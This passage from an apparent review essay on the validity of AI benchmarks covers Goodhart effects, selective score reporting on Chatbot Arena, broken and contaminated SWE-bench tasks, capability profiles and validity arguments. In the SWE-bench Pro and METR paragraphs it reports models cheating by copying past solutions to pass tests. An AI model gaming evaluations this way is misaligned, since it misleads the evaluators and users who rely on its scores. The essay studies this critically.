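is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if value and resource cost both add up across attributes, each attribute's cost per unit stays above some minimum, and the value gained per unit of resources spent on any attribute shrinks towards zero. Then, whatever attributes the metric includes, optimising it will eventually push true value below any level u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

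The team's loss is limited because effort on clarity can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 3.16. If y could become negative without limit, as a debt can, and each further unit of debt did more harm than the last, the loss would be unlimited too. The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were x + y, every split would be worth 10, and ignoring clarity wouldn't reduce the value.

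Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to prevent the loss. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that the machine can raise its score only with spare resources. This is hard because the designer may not know which attributes the metric omits. Another is to stop the machine or change its metric in time. In the example, a manager who watches both qualities could reward accuracy until x reaches 5 and then stop. The theorem assumes a fixed metric and a machine that optimises it completely, and few benchmarks in AI research meet both conditions.

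The result also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but much of AI's progress has come from adding resources. If the team got twenty units instead of ten and spent fifteen on accuracy and five on clarity, the true value would be 6.11, higher than any split of ten could give. Scores on different capability tests have mostly risen together, which suggests that competition between capabilities has not been severe. The danger is probably greater for qualities that don't improve automatically as models grow, and the poor agreement among safety benchmarks suggests that safety includes some of these.

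### Choosing the best of many scores

A high place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, brings a company a good deal of publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million of the site's contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

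To see how much this could help, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. This is the regressional mechanism, since selecting the highest score also selects the one most inflated by luck.

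LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't really conflict. That is true, but a company that can choose between two scores will still choose the higher one. LMArena's better argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, and the luck that helped a version get selected doesn't carry over to these new votes. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

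LMArena's estimate is more believable than the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because the paper reports the simulation's results inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The simulated gain also depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume, as LMArena points out. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on it.

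New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the winning version appeals to voters because its answers are longer or more flattering, later voters will probably prefer it too. LMArena says that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true if the company's goal is to please voters. The software developer Simon Willison complains that LMArena's first replies didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the losing scores.

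Singh and colleagues also tested whether companies could train for the Arena. They trained three versions of one small model with the same amount of training, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the data from the Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The share of wins rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the large multiple-choice test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

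LMArena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not directly measure human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena, but Goodhart warned that a correlation found before anyone trains for a test should not be trusted once they do. The flat MMLU scores show that the gain was specific, but it may still be worthwhile, since a model may get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts.

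Optimisation is the main cause of the Arena's problem, and the rules made optimisation easier by letting companies hide scores. Retiring old models while users' questions change causes a separate fault in the test. In one of the team's four-model simulations, removing a model halfway through changed the ranking of the others, even though nobody was trying to raise a score.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

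SWE-bench, a test of programming, takes its problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a change to the code, which passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024. It became a standard measure of progress in coding, but OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

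OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

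The 59.4% covers only the problems that OpenAI's model found hard, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass these fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any benchmark with some broken questions will develop this problem as models improve, even if nobody targets the score, because a growing share of the questions the models still get wrong will be broken.

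Contamination made matters worse, because the projects are public and their code ends up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each reproduced details of some official solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. When tests reject good solutions for lacking an unstated detail, models that remember the detail from training have an advantage.

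OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This goes somewhat beyond its evidence, which shows that the models had seen some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores. The evidence does support blaming faulty tests and contamination more than deliberate optimisation.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that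 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

The best score is hard to reconcile with the engineers' count. They thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests were too lenient, which would raise scores. That leaves about 25% in which the tests or instructions would tend to make a correct solution fail. If models failed all of these, no score could exceed about 75%, so either many of the tasks were less broken than they looked or models had found another way to pass them. Models may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* suggests another possibility, reporting that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. SWE-bench Pro was a faulty test even without the copying, which added a form of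 optimisation in which the model raises its score without doing the work.

Cheating can make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR's estimates are very uncertain at these lengths, but the choice of counting rule matters more than any of the usual sources of error. The most likely cause of the cheating is that the model pursued the score on tasks that allowed cheating to succeed. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what Sol can do honestly, but it may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks properly.

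### When the concept follows the metric

In all these cases, people could still say what the metric was supposed to measure and complain that it no longer did. *The Evaluation Trap* describes a different process, in which the concept changes to fit the test. Researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of a broad capability, then build systems to succeed on it. As those systems become the main examples of the capability, people start to define it by what the systems do. Goodhart's law assumes a fixed goal that the measure drifts away from, but here the goal changes to match the measure, so the gap between them closes and nobody sees a problem.

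*The Evaluation Trap* uses the example of a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux and colleagues for machines capable of "autonomous learning". They object that current models learn almost nothing after release, and they want systems that keep learning from the world. But the paper argues that their proposed tests, such as counting the attempts a system needs to reach a given standard, measure only results. A system that adjusts to feedback could get the same score as one that imitates this with fixed parameters.

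To catch this sort of mismatch, the paper proposes that evaluators start by stating the capability they claim to measure. They then identify the theory behind it, work out what a system would need according to that theory, and ask whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from one that succeeds in a simpler way. The paper says it would count against this method if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new situations just as well.

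Like Borsboom's account of validity, the method requires knowing what goes on inside the system, which is difficult. The paper describes several theories of learning that partly conflict, so evaluators would have to choose one before they could derive anything from it. The paper's worked example concerns only one proposal's tests, which is weak evidence that a whole field has redefined learning.

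Changing a concept to suit a measurement is sometimes justified. Kelvin's redefinition of temperature helped physics, but it rested on a theory that could show when a thermometer was wrong. If "reasoning" comes to mean whatever reasoning benchmarks reward, there is no such theory to show when a benchmark is wrong.

Measures can change people's aims as well as their concepts. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and ends up caring about the steps. Numbers are attractive partly because they are clear and everyone can compare them. But Nguyen thinks people lose something by adopting them, because a standard that works for everyone can't be adjusted to one person's life.

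In the example of accuracy and clarity, the main safeguard is that a manager who cares about both will notice the damage when x goes past 5. Value capture removes that safeguard, because a manager who has come to care only about accuracy will regard x = 10 as the best possible result. Some AI researchers may have come to want higher scores for their own sake, but Nguyen's argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how many. OpenAI's audits suggest that capture is at least incomplete, since a company that cared only about its coding score would be unlikely to have spent months showing that the test was broken.

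### Ideas that a benchmark cannot reward

In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that even a metric that measures its target well can harm research if it determines which ideas survive. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, meaning the use of a trait for something other than what it evolved for. Bones in the mammalian middle ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. Research ideas can also turn out to be useful for a purpose nobody foresaw, but only if somebody keeps working on them. If funding, publication and jobs all depend on benchmark scores, ideas that don't raise scores may disappear before anyone discovers their use. The researchers accept that benchmarks have been very productive, but object to having one dominant rule for selecting research.

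It argues that the risk is greatest for questions about whether AI is safe, interpretable or aligned with human values. People have to work out together what counts as safe, whereas whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is judging. Decades of experience also suggest that capability benchmarks track real progress, but researchers have no comparable experience with safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree, which supports this part of the argument.

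The historical cases are less convincing as evidence against benchmarks. Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, dates back to a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors and became popular in AI only in 1986. This shows that an idea can find an unexpected use, but by the paper's own dating, AI's benchmark era began in 1987, so benchmarks can't explain the delay. Graphics cards survived because people played computer games. A conference accepted the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other, even though one reviewer doubted the paper was strong enough.

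Two other cases fit better. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network that can retain information over long sequences. It received little attention for years while the field preferred methods that did better on then-current benchmarks, but it later powered voice assistants. Researchers also tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but the approach began to outperform others only around 2014. The paper acknowledges that it needed more data and computing power first. A benchmark that ranked neural translation low in 1997 was therefore probably right about the systems of that time, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that nobody should work on the approach.

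All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so at most they show that selection by benchmark can delay an idea. To show that it has destroyed one, we would need to know what the idea would have led to. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can know this, and compare protecting ideas to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove important. The comparison gives a reason to keep some variety, but no way to decide how much, and research money spent on protecting one idea isn't available for another.

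They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing. This trend can be observed, but the paper concedes that industrial funding, the cost of computing and agreement on methods that work could all have contributed to it. Theoretical models of scientific communities suggest that groups that share less information take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the right answer. In such models, researchers can see what would have happened otherwise by running the same community again with different rules, which they can't do with the history of AI.

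The proposed remedies would keep benchmarks but reduce their influence over which research gets published and funded. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. Funders could support unfashionable work for a limited time and later check what it produced. Reviewers could treat strong disagreement about a paper as a sign that it might be important. When several papers are about equally good, a conference could choose among them by lottery.

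The lottery could also provide some of the missing evidence. If chance alone decides which of two similar papers gets accepted, researchers can compare what happens to the accepted and rejected papers over the next ten years. This would show how much an idea's survival depends on being selected, though not what AI would look like without benchmarks.

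## Profiles of scores and arguments for validity

The simplest remedy for a misleading metric is to report more metrics. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using a slate of metrics and warn against combining them into a single score. For example, they would not judge diversity at a technology company only by the percentage of recruits from under-represented groups, because many of those recruits may soon leave. They would also consider figures for promotion, retention and share ownership, and listen to employees' own accounts.

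HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, did something similar for language models. It aimed to report seven kinds of measurement (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency) for each of 16 core tasks. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its results. If a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs to know how well calibrated the model is, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

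Evaluators can also break down one metric by group. Suppose a model that diagnoses skin conditions is right for 94% of 900 patients with light skin and 70% of 100 patients with dark skin. Its overall accuracy of 91.6% hides the difference. Model cards, short documents that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to accompany models, include such breakdowns. Breaking down a metric requires more data, though. With only 100 patients, the 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. An evaluator who compares 20 groups should also expect about one "significant" gap by chance.

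### What a slate leaves unsolved

More metrics don't help if they all depend on the same faulty data. Thomas and Uminsky describe research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer on which items in a medical record predict a stroke. Some of the best predictors, such as a benign breast lump or a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The records showed only who had seen a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for stroke, not everyone who had had one. The model had largely learned to recognise people who use health care a lot, and any accuracy or calibration figure based on those codes would have the same flaw. A separate source of data can expose such problems. In the 2000s, English hospitals reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly.

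Thomas and Uminsky also argue that several metrics are harder to game than one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. They give no figures on whether gaming fell, and the firm still had to combine the seven criteria into a single sum of money for each bonus. Another of their examples counts against the argument. Essay-grading software in at least 22 American states relies mainly on measures such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. The software gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish, because correctly spelled nonsense can satisfy all of these measures at once.

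A long list of tests also gives companies more results to choose from when they advertise a model. If ten equally good models take 20 unrelated tests, each model has an 88% chance of coming first on at least one.

Readers may still combine the separate scores into one. HELM's own leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that each one beat, averaged across tasks. Adding a new model can change the existing models' win rates, just as it can change their average ranks. But publishing the separate results lets a hospital and a novelist each apply their own priorities to them.

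### Profiles of demands and abilities

Each score in a profile also depends on how hard its questions are. A model that scores 80% in law and 60% in chemistry may know more chemistry than law if the chemistry questions were harder. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to remove this dependence by rating what each question demands.

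The 18 scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten simple additions need no more arithmetical skill than one, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

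Each level has a written description and three example questions. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

For the 2025 preprint of the paper, the team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings showed that many benchmarks require abilities their makers didn't intend to test, or have no questions at some levels of the ability they did intend to test.

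To find a model's ability on one scale, the team keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher. It then fits a logistic curve and defines ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, as METR does with task length. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Filling the test with copies of the level-5 questions would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but wouldn't change its ability. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a rank or the factors from factor analysis.

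A profile lists a model's ability on every scale. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would hide this, because the model's average ability is higher than the task's average demand. In the preprint, the main advantage of larger models was more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

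Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, which uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. On familiar kinds of questions, these predictors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and their probabilities were more accurate. The team claims a larger advantage on new tasks and benchmarks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's secondary authors, cites preprint figures showing that the average gap between predicted and actual success rates on unfamiliar material was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. The rating-based predictors were only slightly better than the fine-tuned model at identifying which questions a model would get right.

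The result is still useful because someone deciding when a person should check a model's work needs trustworthy probabilities, and a benchmark average gives every question the same probability. It is also more direct evidence of practical value than Zhu's small gain from replacing an average with three statistical factors. But the trained predictors made the best predictions, so a buyer who compares two profiles by eye may not do as well.

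A profile still needs sound scales, but the rubrics establish only the order of their levels. If the top level were numbered 6 instead of 5, the same answers would put Llama's ability at roughly 4.6. Llama would still usually succeed at level 4 and usually fail at the top level, and for many purposes that is enough to know.

The scales also overlap. A question can stay in the natural-science group if it requires level 4 knowledge and level 4 reasoning, so a model may fail it for lack of either. Ratings can predict failure well just by tracking difficulty, so better predictions don't prove that a model has 18 separate abilities.

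### Kane's account of validity

Even a good profile of scores doesn't establish what we can conclude from it. The psychometrician Michael Kane argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. A French exam may be a good basis for placing pupils in classes but a poor one for hiring a court interpreter, so nobody can judge whether the exam is valid without knowing what conclusion it is meant to support.

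On Kane's account, anyone who relies on a score has to set out every step from the score to the conclusion and examine the evidence for each. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by Freiesleben and Zezulka, repeats his comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span makes the bridge useless. More ambitious conclusions need more steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka think this account is compatible with Borsboom's. Borsboom explains what it is for a test to measure something, while Kane explains how people can justify what they infer from it.

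They put the idea in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. They describe four steps for building such an argument:

1. State exactly what you want to infer.
2. List the conditions that would make the inference valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
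4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

### From ImageNet scores to progress

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply these steps to ImageNet. The best error rate in its contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as a sign of progress in image classification generally. That conclusion depends on three smaller inferences.

| Inference | From | To | What has to be true |
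|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Errors on the test images | Errors on new images of the same kind | The models are independent of the test images, which are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | Errors on ImageNet-like images | Errors on other image benchmarks | Results hold up across datasets, tasks and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | Errors across benchmarks | Errors at image classification in general | The task, the categories and the metric capture what image classification is |

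Generalisation is fairly secure because the test had roughly 100 images per category and statistical checks found little random variation in the scores. But researchers reused the test images for years, so the models were not fully independent of them.

The ImageNet replications showed that extrapolation works for rankings but not for error rates. Simon Kornblith and colleagues also found that 16 ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order on other image tasks. However, even small distortions of an image can cause many mistakes. The size of the improvements is also uncertain, because the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

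Conceptualisation is harder to check, because it depends partly on what people mean by image classification. ImageNet's 1,000 categories cover a wide range of objects, but they include 90 dog breeds that the organisers added to make the task harder. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label, but the answer key lists only one. To compensate, the organisers let each model make five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label.

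This rule can give odd results. Suppose a photograph shows a miniature schnauzer in a street. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. One that guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" gets none, although its answers are far more sensible.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore agree with Hardt that ImageNet's rankings support a claim about progress but its error rates do not. The evidence does not support the conclusion that computers made only an eighth as many mistakes in 2015 as in 2010.

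The same method can restrain pessimistic conclusions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. The results support the claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, but not the broader idea, which some researchers wondered about, that life outcomes are unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 features each, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. Interviews also revealed causes that the survey had missed, including one girl's strong support network outside her immediate family. People who infer from a low benchmark score that AI can't do something need to rule out similar explanations.

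### Matching evidence to claims

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to begin, which is to ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim concerns a criterion, so anyone can check it by giving the system the textbook questions. The second concerns a construct and needs much more support, including evidence that the Olympiad problems cover what mathematical reasoning involves and that the results agree with other tests of it.

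Salaudeen and colleagues think the Olympiad results already give reasonable support to the textbook claim, because Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. This is doubtful, since the Olympiad is for school pupils and its problems are meant to be solvable without university mathematics. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves list coverage of the relevant content as one of five kinds of validity to check, so even a modest-looking claim about the textbook needs evidence that the test covers the relevant material.

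Their approach also keeps evaluators from rejecting useful results. A test that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim, and evaluators can't build a new test for every claim someone wants to make.

### Writing the theory down

Other proposals ask evaluators to state what they think the ability they are testing consists of. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page form for tests of social abilities such as empathy. The form records the theory behind the test, the components of that theory that the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and the conclusions that the scores do and don't support.

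One example is a hypothetical empathy test in which a model reads about someone's situation and chooses an emotion from a list. The card uses a theory in which empathy has four components: sharing other people's feelings, distinguishing them from one's own, taking another's perspective, and regulating emotion. The test covers only perspective-taking, so a high score doesn't justify calling the model empathetic. According to the card, the list of emotions may also reflect Western assumptions.

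Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues use the case of Tessa to argue for the card. Tessa was a chatbot that an American eating-disorders charity withdrew in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss advice. But they don't mention any benchmark that led the charity to trust Tessa, so it is unclear that a card would have helped. They accept that a card can't show whether its theory is right, and that two people may fill it in differently for the same test. They consider such disagreements informative because the cards make them visible.

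Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, make a more statistical version of this argument. An evaluator who reports average accuracy is already using classical test theory, in which a score is the true level plus random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions. But language models are sensitive to wording, and the same few people often write a whole benchmark in one style. If a model handles that style badly, adding more questions in the same style won't correct the result. Jo and Wilson therefore recommend testing several wordings of each question.

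They also compared four theories of capability on the same data, using seven small open models and eight tasks. One theory equates capability with average accuracy. Another, item response theory, gives more credit for success on hard questions. The other two divide capability into skills and infer from a model's mistakes which skills it lacks. Average accuracy and item response theory usually ranked the models in the same order. But for one model with the same accuracy on two tasks, item response theory estimated a lower ability on one of them because its questions were easier.

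The disagreement between the two theories of skills was more serious. Several models did badly at recommending films. Under the first theory, the only available explanation was weak social reasoning. Under the second, which included knowledge of the world as a separate skill, many of the mistakes counted as gaps in that knowledge, and the models scored much higher on social reasoning for the same answers. A developer who relied on the first theory might try to improve the wrong skill.

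Jo and Wilson want evaluators to fill in a card that records what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they considered, and whether another theory would change the result. The last item is especially useful because it requires evaluators to check something, not just describe it. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that engineers may prefer a quick average for choosing between designs. That seems reasonable, since the rankings hardly changed, as long as nobody uses the average to diagnose what a model lacks.

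### Looking inside the model

All of these methods rely on a model's answers, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other. Some models did well on popular tests even when they saw only one of the sentences, so they must have been using clues in its wording.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could reveal such shortcuts directly. It could also supply the causal evidence that Borsboom's account requires. One early success involves a kind of medical model that first identifies concepts doctors recognise in an X-ray, then uses them to judge how severe a patient's arthritis is. When experts corrected the concepts, the judgments improved significantly.

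The method requires explanations that other researchers could prove wrong, reproduce and use to predict new behaviour, and Lee and colleagues admit that many current explanations don't meet these requirements. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A component that becomes active before the model chooses a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is biased, but the evaluator can't tell which it represents from the training texts and has to test the model on sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

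Real cases have the same problem. By studying a model's activity during chats, researchers found a component associated with refusing harmful requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. For now, interpretability depends on behavioural tests to confirm its explanations, so it can add to those tests but not replace them. Researchers also discovered the shortcut in language inference by removing a sentence, without looking inside any model.

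### Cost, formality and better decisions

Validity arguments take time, and the people who need them often can't complete them. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that most researchers use benchmarks that others built, so they don't control how the questions were chosen. A hospital buying a model has even less information and may not know whether the developer trained the model on the test, which is the first thing it would need to check.

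A card takes less work, but it can easily become a formality. A company could paste the same paragraph about limitations into every release and keep advertising the model as empathetic. The fourth step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure offers a way to detect this. Their ImageNet argument began with a claim about error rates and ended with a narrower one about rankings. If a company's claims never get narrower after it examines the evidence, the examination is probably a formality.

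The validity of benchmark scores matters more as governments begin to use them. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models have additional legal duties. If the benchmarks don't track risk, the law may burden the wrong companies and reassure the public without good reason.

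There is little evidence yet that any of these proposals leads to better decisions. The predictions from capability profiles come closest, because Zhou and colleagues compared them with other methods on questions the predictors had not seen. But predicting answers to test questions is different from helping a buyer choose well. The evidence for the frameworks and cards consists of worked examples and case studies, which show that people can apply them but not that they improve decisions.

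An experiment could fill this gap at modest cost. Researchers could ask people who buy AI systems to choose a model for a specific job, giving some an average score, some a profile of scores and some a validity argument. They could then run all the models on the job to see which group chose best. They could also ask the buyers with profiles how they decided, to see how many had averaged the scores.

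## Evaluation by interpretation and participation

An experiment on how buyers choose models needs a way to tell which model did the job best. This is fairly easy for fixing software bugs but harder for illustrating a schoolbook about Pakistan, because well-informed people may disagree about what a good illustration would show. Some critics think such work has no single correct verdict that a better test could find. They would ask the people concerned what the result means to them and treat their reasons as part of the evaluation.

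### The wink

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink in 1968 to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description reports that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the person was doing by it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who made thick description the aim of his discipline, pointed out that the same movement could be a conspiratorial signal, a parody of someone else's wink or a rehearsal for one.

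*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Kula Ring, which Bronisław Malinowski studied in the Trobriand Islands. The islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Someone who recorded only the trades would find them baffling. Malinowski explained that the objects symbolized achievement and social standing.

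Interpretivists conclude that meaning depends on the context and on who is interpreting. Dependence on context is only a minor problem for metrics. A thumbs-up signals approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa, but a benchmark could store a different right answer for each region. Dependence on the interpreter is more serious, because if two people from the same town can read the same picture differently without either being mistaken, the benchmark has no single right answer to store.

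### Pictures of South Asia

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, by Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google Research, describes how people judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. Researchers usually evaluate such pictures by comparing them statistically with reference images or using software to classify skin tone and apparent gender. Qadri's team instead recruited 37 people through local partners: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India.

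The participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as a request for Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Each then commented alone on the resulting images and said whether they represented the culture well. The team deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. In four-hour workshops, the participants discussed the images, tried new prompts and talked about what they wanted from such pictures. The team grouped the participants' judgments under five headings.

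| Dimension | What people asked | What someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something typical absent? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Does this belong to our culture or a similar one? | Saris looked north Indian, not Marathi |
| Coherence | Do these things go together? | Chinese-looking lanterns appeared at Sinhalese New Year |
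| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about us? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

Only the first of these involves a single real object to compare with the picture. A count of skin tones would not show that people were boating at a Sikh temple, or that women were dressed for a picnic at a press club where they usually go to protest. What counted as diversity also depended on the place. A participant from Kashmir said that showing Muslims might add diversity elsewhere, but that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women too.

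A benchmark that scores images separately can miss the complaint about beards, because each picture of a bearded man may be accurate and the stereotype appears only when the pictures all look alike. Two Pakistani participants had a similar argument about clothes. One defended traditional dress as typical, and the other replied that at least one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

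Qadri and colleagues want thick methods to complement thin ones, not replace them. They say researchers still have to test which method suits which dimension and work out how developers should use the results. The study didn't score the same images with existing metrics, so it shows what people care about but not how often those metrics' scores would have differed from people's judgments.

Some of the participants' complaints could become metrics. For example, a program can count the beards once someone has explained why they matter. But participants often couldn't say what was wrong, except that a picture had a certain "vibe", and nobody can write a scoring rule from that.

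A defender of objective measurement could also accept the whole study by treating its results as facts about an audience. It may be an objective fact that nine out of eleven Pakistanis would dislike a picture. Interpretivists reply that the discussions changed what people thought, so the verdict depends partly on how the researchers ask. That is a reason to report the procedure along with the result, but it doesn't show that either is subjective.

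### When judges disagree

Agreement between judges is a standard test of reliability. If two people give the same picture very different scores, evaluators usually suspect vague instructions or careless judges. An interpretivist may say instead that both judges are right, but if that were true of every disagreement, nobody could be a bad judge.

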